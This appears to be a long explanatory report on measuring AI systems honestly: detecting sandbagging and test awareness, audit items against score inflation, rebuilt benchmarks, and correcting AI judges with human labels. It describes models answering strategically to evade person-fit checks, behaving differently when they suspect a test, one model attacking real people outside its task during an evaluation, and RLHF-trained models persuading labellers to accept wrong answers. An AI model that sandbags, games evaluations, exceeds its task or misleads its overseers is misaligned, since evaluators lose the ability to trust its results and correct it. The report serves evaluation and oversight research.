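Uniform caution mostly escapes the person-fit test because it produces the same pattern as an ordinary model with a higher score. To catch it, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the model's ability on a 40-item test with its past record. Uniform caution raised ability by a median of 1.69 logits, and the comparison flagged 84% of the runs that used it. Flagging a model when either test did so caught 94% to 97% of runs of every kind, but this rule necessarily flags at least as many ordinary models as person-fit alone.

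If strategic answering is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. In a group of 100 systems, five of them selectively cautious, person-fit would flag four or five of the cautious systems and about ten ordinary ones.

A past record is of limited use for judging a new system. If June's chatbot refuses many more harmful requests than January's, it may be safer, or it may recognise the test. A second benchmark can help distinguish the two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models with high scores on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. A big gain on HarmBench with no loss on OR-Bench-Hard would therefore be worth investigating, although a model that had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones would produce the same result.

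Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used only prompts to make models answer strategically in this experiment. They didn't train any model to evade detection, and they acknowledge that prompted models may be easier to catch. A system that knew the item difficulties could imitate a weaker one by failing mainly the hard items, and person-fit statistics would not flag its answers.

The method also assumes that the models used for calibration behaved normally. In the chemistry example, the distorted curve gives a system of ability 2 a 52% chance of passing. Strategic systems at that level pass 44% of the time, while a system that tries its best passes 88% of the time. The system that tries its best fits the curve worse, so a person-fit test could flag it instead of the strategic ones.

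### How often models suspect a test

A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute. The figure doesn't show how often, if ever, the model changed its behaviour.

Anthropic used a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed transcripts of safety audits, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the level at which awareness affected a concrete choice, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the choices became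 better or worse, or by how much.

A system's belief that nothing is real can make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its task during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found in simulated replications that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

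There is less evidence that models underperform spontaneously. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an earlier UK AISI report, says that models could sandbag when prompted but that there was not yet evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than Anthropic believes.

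The 96% figure is weak evidence against the calibration of an ordinary mathematics benchmark, because the questions are obviously a test and a model that recognises this may simply try to answer them. The figure is more troubling for safety benchmarks, where a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Such a high rate of suspicion also makes its effect hard to measure. Only about 20 of 500 runs would be free of suspicion, and those would probably involve unusual scenarios, so comparing them with the other 480 wouldn't isolate the effect of awareness.

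Suppose a chatbot acts unsafely in 10% of cases when it suspects nothing and in 5% when it suspects a test. If it suspects half of the tests in January, the measured rate is 7.5%. If it suspects 96% of them in June, the rate falls to 5.2%, even though its behaviour in ordinary use has not changed.

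## Audit items and fresh human labels

A company can ask people to label a random sample of what its chatbot is writing now in its ordinary work, where any suspicion that it is being tested would matter less. It can also add test questions that avoid the patterns the chatbot has practised on, so that practice on a benchmark's style would have less effect on the results.

### Questions that break the pattern

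Koretz and Béguin proposed a *self-monitoring assessment*, a test that mixes audit items in with the regular ones to compare results on the two. If pupils improve on both, the gain is probably real, but if they improve only on the regular items, the score is probably inflated.

*Content audit items* cover material that matters to the conclusion but that the test normally omits. *Style audit items* cover familiar material in an unfamiliar form. For example, pupils who have memorised the 3:4:5 triangle might get a Pythagoras question that needs a calculator because the answer isn't a whole number. For the chatbot whose reward model ignored admissions of uncertainty and overvalued length, a content audit item could be a question that nobody can answer yet. A style audit item could ask for an ordinary explanation in two plain sentences, which leaves no room for padding or headings.

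Style can matter even when the content stays the same. Koretz and Béguin cite a study of GRE mathematics questions in which close copies of a question were generally easier for test takers than questions that shared only its mathematics.

Whoever writes an audit item first has to decide what the score is meant to show. Koretz and Béguin criticise an American panel for concluding that any growth on NAEP, the federal test, should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the tests differed in format and difficulty. But if format has no bearing on what people want to know about pupils, a gain that shrinks when the format changes is a sign of score inflation.

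Making the whole test unpredictable would be simpler in principle, but Koretz and Béguin think it impractical because it would take a huge number of new tasks and make one year's test hard to link to the next.

### Audit items inside an anchor link

Audit items can expose a fault that anchor items alone can't. In the earlier example, all five anchors became 1 logit easier, so linking gave a gain of 1.8 logits when the true gain was 0.8, and every drift statistic looked normal. Suppose January's test had also contained audit items with an average difficulty of 0.1. June's separate calibration would have put them at −0.7, because the systems had improved by 0.8. Linking through the anchors adds 1.8, which moves the audit items to 1.1. That is 1 logit harder than in January, although nobody has changed the items, so the link has overstated the gain by 1 logit.

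The calculation works only because the audit items were there in January, since items that first appeared in June might simply be hard. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs, which differ mainly in how they deal with this:

| When the audit items enter | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the first test, then every year | All items share a scale from the start | Nobody knows yet which patterns teachers will exploit, and the audit items become familiar |
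| Several blocks in the first test, then one block a year in rotation | Each block stays fresh for longer | The blocks have to differ from one another in style |
| After two or more years | Writers can aim at known patterns and published coaching tips | Earlier inflation is already in the scale |
| One set at the start and another later | The early set links the later one to the original scale | The link fails if the early set has inflated too |
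| Later, with a link through pupils elsewhere who don't face the same stakes | A late audit can still share the original scale | It costs more, and the other pupils may try less hard or follow another curriculum |

Koretz and Béguin expected audits that start late to be among the most common. Such an audit can compare schools, though it can't measure total score inflation. If coaching causes the gap between regular and audit items, the gap should be wider where coaching is more common. A study of Kentucky's state test applied this reasoning without purpose-built audit items by comparing new questions with reused ones. In three of four mathematics comparisons, the new questions were slightly harder, relative to the reused ones, in schools whose scores had risen most. The study found no such relationship in reading. The new questions resembled the reused ones, so coaching may have raised scores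 on both and hidden part of the effect.

The design that relies on pupils elsewhere is troublesome in schools and cheap with AI. Koretz and Béguin knew of one high-school trial in which most pupils left the difficult written questions blank, which would make audit items of that kind look too hard and inflation look too small. A stored January chatbot doesn't lose interest. The company can write audit items in June and run both chatbots on everything:

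| | Regular items | Audit items |
|---|---|---|
| January's chatbot | 50% | 40% |
| June's chatbot | 73% | 52% |
| Gain in logits | 1.0 | 0.5 |

January's results show how much harder the audit items were than the regular items before the latest training. About half of the gain on the regular items carried over to the audit items. The other half may be inflation, or it may be a real skill that the audit items don't test, so someone still has to read the questions to tell which.

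### The New York pilots

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports the first trial of self-monitoring assessments, in New York State schools. Score inflation there was already well documented, so the trial tested whether audit items could detect it. During the first three years of the state's testing programme, average scores in eighth-grade mathematics rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP scores did over the four years spanning that period.

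They ran three studies in grades 4, 7 and 8:

| Study | Pupils | Audit items |
|---|---|---|
| A | Random samples of fewer than 10,000 pupils for each form of a separate field test | Six per form, chosen by the researchers |
| B | About a quarter of the state's schools for each form of the real test | At most four per form, chosen by the researchers |
| C | The whole state, on the real test | A larger number, chosen by the state's contractor, on standards it had never tested before |

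Koretz and colleagues took most of their items from other public tests, including NAEP and the state tests of Massachusetts and Pennsylvania. The audit began after years of regular testing, so nobody knew how hard the audit items would have been for uncoached pupils. The researchers looked instead at pupils whose previous score was up to three points below the cut-off for "Proficient". Schools gain most by raising these pupils to "Proficient", and earlier research had found that they make extra progress on high-stakes tests but not on low-stakes ones.

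The fourth-grade results were encouraging. In all seven samples, the gap between regular and audit items was significantly larger for pupils just below the cut-off than for others, with p < 0.001 in six of them. Poverty was less strongly and less consistently related to the gap. In the largest study, its effect on individual pupils was about a third as big as that of being just below the cut-off.

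The audit items worked less well in the higher grades. On most of the seventh-grade forms, regular and audit items were almost equally difficult, which suggests that the audit items weren't different enough to work. The researchers had deliberately changed little besides the predictable feature, so that nothing else could explain a gap. In one grade the regular test seems to have become less predictable, which left little for the audit items to detect.

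All three studies suffered from very unreliable difference scores. The reliability of a difference between two scores with equal variances is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(\rho_{11} + \rho_{22}) - \rho_{12}}{1 - \rho_{12}}$$

where $\rho_{11}$ and $\rho_{22}$ are the reliabilities of the two scores and $\rho_{12}$ is their correlation. If a long regular test has a reliability of 0.9, a handful of audit items has 0.5, and the two correlate at 0.65, the difference has a reliability of only 0.14. About six sevenths of the variation between pupils' gaps would be noise. The real figures were often worse. Five of the eight fourth-grade forms reached 0.10, but only two forms in the other grades did. Koretz and colleagues set aside every form below 0.05.

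Noise of this kind makes real effects harder to find, so it can't easily explain the fourth-grade pattern. It also makes a null result weak evidence that there is no effect. An AI company has an easier task, because it wants one system's average gap instead of a ranking of pupils by their gaps, and it can ask hundreds of audit questions. With 500 regular and 500 audit items and accuracies around 70%, the gap has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

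### Audits or experiments

Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick (2010) criticised the proposal before the pilots took place, in *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments*, a comment in the journal that had published it. The comment also covers cheating and computerised adaptive testing. An adaptive test with a large, varied question bank is another defence against coaching, since pupils can't tell which questions they will get. It protects less well against a coach who knows the questions' shared style, and it doesn't measure how much score inflation remains.

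Briggs (2010), in *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*, preferred experiments to audit items. The New York design had to assume that pupils near the cut-off differed from others in the coaching they received and not in some other way that affected their performance on the audit items. Random assignment would remove that assumption, but few schools would agree to let a lottery decide which pupils they coached.

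AI developers can run such an experiment without anyone's consent. They can train two copies of a model, one with added benchmark-like data, and compare them on the benchmark and on real tasks. Singh and colleagues did the first half of this by training models with and without data from Chatbot Arena. But outsiders who can't retrain the model still need audit items.

Koretz and Béguin point out that audit items can reduce reported gains but never raise them, so an organisation that profits from rising scores has little reason to include any. They conclude that audits need a change in policy or an independent body with no stake in the gains. A developer advertising a benchmark score likewise has little reason to include audit items.

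### Rebuilt benchmarks

The usual AI counterpart of an audit is a newly written version of a known benchmark. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI created one called GSM1k by having people write about 1,200 school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a public set that many developers used. Some model families scored consistently lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, by up to about 8 percentage points, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that leaked questions were part of the cause.

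For a model that gets about 80% right on both sets, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a 3-point drop could be chance. A pattern across whole model families is better evidence than any single gap.

A new set may also just be harder. The *retro-holdout* method, also from 2024, is meant to rule this out by checking that a new set is indistinguishable from the original. The checks include asking people to tell the two apart and comparing the scores of models that predate the original benchmark. Researchers used the method to rebuild part of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and ran 20 models on both versions. Some models' public scores were as much as 16 points too high.

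Like other parallel forms, GSM1k and retro-holdouts can detect memorised questions but not skill that depends on a particular style of question. The small drop in leading models' scores on GSM1k in 2024 is therefore good evidence that they hadn't merely memorised GSM8K, but weak evidence that they could solve the same mathematics in an unfamiliar form.

Later work replaces the one-off rebuild with a continuing supply of new tests. For *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) keep a private bank of 220,000 graduate-level questions and draw an unseen test from it for each run. They followed nearly 60 models for 30 months and report that rankings were stable, that models reached a ceiling on memorised knowledge, and that they found contamination which fixed benchmarks can't detect.

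If each run used 1,000 random questions, 60 runs would expose only about 24% of a bank that size. But all the questions follow one specification, so developers could learn their general style over 30 months even if none leaked. LLMEval-Fair also relies on an AI judge that agrees with human experts 90% of the time. If answers are marked either right or wrong and all the disagreements go in one direction, the average score could be off by 10 percentage points, even with fresh questions.

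### Correcting the judge's average

Human labels on a random sample of current outputs can correct such an error. They measure how far the judge is wrong about what the system writes today, while frozen anchors show whether the judge has changed. Sampling from real conversations also avoids the problem of a system that behaves differently in tests.

The method is *prediction-powered inference*. A judge scores all $N$ outputs, and people score a random sample of $n$ of them. Writing $f$ for the judge's score and $h$ for the human one, the estimate is

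$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(h(x_j) - f(x_j)\big)$$

In June the chatbot writes 10,000 answers, and the judge passes 80% of them. People label a random sample of 200. On those 200, the human scores average 0.12 lower than the judge's, so the corrected pass rate is $0.80 - 0.12 = 0.68$.

The width of the interval depends on how much the judge's errors vary. Suppose 16% of all answers are passed by the judge but failed by people, and 4% are failed by the judge but passed by people. The average difference is then −0.12, the standard deviation of the differences is 0.43, and the standard error of their mean is $0.43/\sqrt{200} = 0.030$. The judge's own average adds almost no uncertainty because it is calculated from 10,000 answers. The 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.74.

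The estimate is unbiased whatever the quality of the judge, though a bad judge makes it less precise. Over repeated samples, the first term averages to the judge's true mean and the second to the true mean of $h - f$, so the judge's mean cancels and the mean human score remains. If the judge rewards flattery, the first term is inflated, but the second removes the same amount on average.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that collecting more comparisons from a biased judge only narrows the interval around the wrong number. In the example, the judge's scores alone give a narrow interval of 0.79 to 0.81, which excludes 0.68.

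Katoch and colleagues put terms for known biases into the statistical model instead of collecting labels. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 had judged, they estimated that extra length helped an answer and that coming from GPT-4's own model family added 0.41 logits, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 60%. A judge's verdicts can't show whether that advantage is favouritism or better answers, but human labels on a sample of the same comparisons could. Katoch and colleagues say that correcting known biases isn't enough to establish validity.

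### What a better judge buys

A judge's leniency costs nothing once it is corrected, as long as the judge is consistent. The next table compares the judge just described with one that passes every answer people pass, plus another 12% of the total. Both have an average of 0.80 and need the same correction:

| Method, with 200 labels | Erratic judge | Consistently lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores alone | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 0.80 ± 0.01 |
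| Human labels alone | 0.68 ± 0.065 | 0.68 ± 0.065 |
| Judge's scores plus correction | 0.68 ± 0.060 | 0.68 ± 0.046 |
| The same, with the judge's weight tuned | 0.68 ± 0.056 | 0.68 ± 0.045 |

The erratic judge agrees with people on 80% of answers, but using it is hardly better than ignoring it. Tuning means multiplying the judge's scores by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, wherever they appear in the formula. The weight is close to 1 for an excellent judge and 0 for a useless one, in which case only the human labels count.

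Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is about 0.4 or higher, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation is 0.26 for the erratic judge and 0.53 for the lenient one. With a tuned weight and plenty of unlabelled outputs, 200 human labels give an estimate as precise as about 330 labels would alone if the squared correlation is 0.4, or 250 if it is 0.2.

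The weight is an estimate, and it can be unstable when there are few labels. Arawjo stabilizes it by moving it towards a target value. The size of the move depends on how uncertain the weight is. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, does not report a result when there are fewer than 15 labels.

Many researchers instead check that a judge agrees well with people on a sample, then run their statistical tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo's simulations show that this produces too many false findings and that, for many common measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". In one demonstration, a judge with "substantial agreement" led to a finding that looked highly significant but was false, even though the imagined researchers had combined several judges, used a held-out validation set and employed two human raters.

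A judge can agree with people on nearly every answer and still make such an error, because the error only has to favour one side. Suppose people would pass 68% of the answers in both January and June. The judge grades January's answers perfectly, and its only fault in June is to wrongly pass 3% of the answers. It therefore agrees with people on 100% of January's answers and 97% of June's. With 10,000 answers from each month, the pass rate it reports rises from 68% to 71%, a difference of more than four standard errors.

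Each month's correction therefore needs that month's labels, and detecting small changes requires many labels. With the erratic judge and 200 labels a month, the company can detect a change in the corrected pass rate only if it exceeds about 8.5 percentage points. To detect a change of 3 points, it would need about 1,800 labels a month.

### A random sample that nobody has trained on

Teams that label only the outputs that worry them can overcorrect the judge's scores. If users complain about 10% of the answers, the judge might overrate those by 0.39 and the rest by 0.09, an average of 0.12. With a mean judge score of 0.80, a team that labelled only the complaints would subtract 0.39 and report 0.41 instead of 0.68. It can safely label complaints at five times the normal rate if it gives each of those labels a fifth of the weight. It also has to make sure that labellers don't skip long or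 difficult answers, because those may be the ones the judge gets wrong.

The labels, like frozen anchors, have to stay out of the judge's training until the company has used them for the estimate. If the judge had memorised all 200 labels, the "corrected" rate would be 0.80 again. Arawjo notes that systems for building AI judges rarely separate the data used to align a judge from the data used to validate it.

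Once the June estimate is final, the company can add June's labels to the training set for its next reward model, since it needs a new sample in July anyway. If labels are too scarce to keep out of training until then, it can divide them into ten parts and train ten judges, each on nine of the parts. It can then correct each judge using the part left out of that judge's training.

### When training reaches the audit items

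Audit items work only while they are unfamiliar. Koretz and Béguin suggest rotating blocks of items, or giving them to only a sample of pupils in the first year so that most pupils have not seen them before the second. If the questions have reached its logs, a language model's developer can undo both precautions in a single training run.

If the gap then closes, the June chatbot may now handle unfamiliar questions as well as familiar ones, or the unfamiliar questions may have become familiar. To tell which, an evaluator can write two audit sets from the same plan in advance, using one every month and the other once a year. If the gap closes on the monthly set but not on the annual one, the monthly questions have become familiar. Questions written after the developer has frozen the model's weights can't have leaked into that model's training, though they could still leak into the next model's.

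### Labellers whom the system has learned to persuade

The correction removes the judge's errors but not the labellers'. That matters most when training has rewarded the system for human approval, as in OpenAI's sycophancy case.

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models by RLHF on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people who were trying to be accurate a few minutes to check each answer. The training did not make the answers more correct, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programming problems.

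A rise of that size would inflate the monthly estimate. If 60% of a chatbot's answers are correct, and labellers accept all of those and 20% of the wrong ones, the corrected pass rate is 0.68. If they accept 44% of the wrong ones, it is 0.78. The estimate would rise by 10 points even though the chatbot had only become more persuasive. A random sample and a careful interval would make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

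One remedy is to apply the correction twice. Experts with enough time and access to sources check a random part of the labelled sample, and the company adds the average difference between their verdicts and the labellers'. In the example this would bring 0.78 back to about 0.60. With only 40 expert checks, the second correction has a standard error of about 0.06, so it would detect a large effect but miss a small one.

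Labellers can also work out their own answer before they read the chatbot's. Zhou's AI judge stopped accepting wrong answers when it solved each problem separately and compared the results, and a person who answers first is likewise harder to mislead. However, each label then takes as long as the task itself.

### Labellers who know less than the system

More time doesn't help a labeller who can't do the task. If a labeller judges 90% of correct answers and 90% of incorrect answers accurately, and the system is correct 95% of the time, the labeller will pass 86% of the system's answers, and about two thirds of those marked wrong will be right.

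The correction can then do harm. A perfect judge would report 0.95, and correcting with the human labels would lower the estimate to 0.86. If the next system were correct 99% of the time, its corrected rate would be 0.89, which would still show four fifths of the improvement. But a system that was right 95% of the time, and whose errors all matched the labellers' mistakes, would have a higher corrected rate than either. Training on these labels would push a policy towards repeating those mistakes.

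Some researchers try to narrow the gap by giving the labeller help from other AI systems. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024. People answering questions about stories they hadn't read were right 60% of the time without help, and 88% of the time after reading a debate in which two language models argued for opposite answers. The models could quote the story and software confirmed the quotations, so the readers lacked information more than ability. A debate about a proof that the reader can't follow gives the reader less to rely on.

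When a task has a checkable result, such as whether a program passes new tests or a forecast comes true, the company can use that result in place of $h$ in the formula. For other tasks, it can send disagreements between the judge and the labellers to a more expert panel without saying which verdict came from whom. It should also send some agreements, because a judge trained on human preferences is likely to share some of people's mistakes, and checking only disagreements would miss them.
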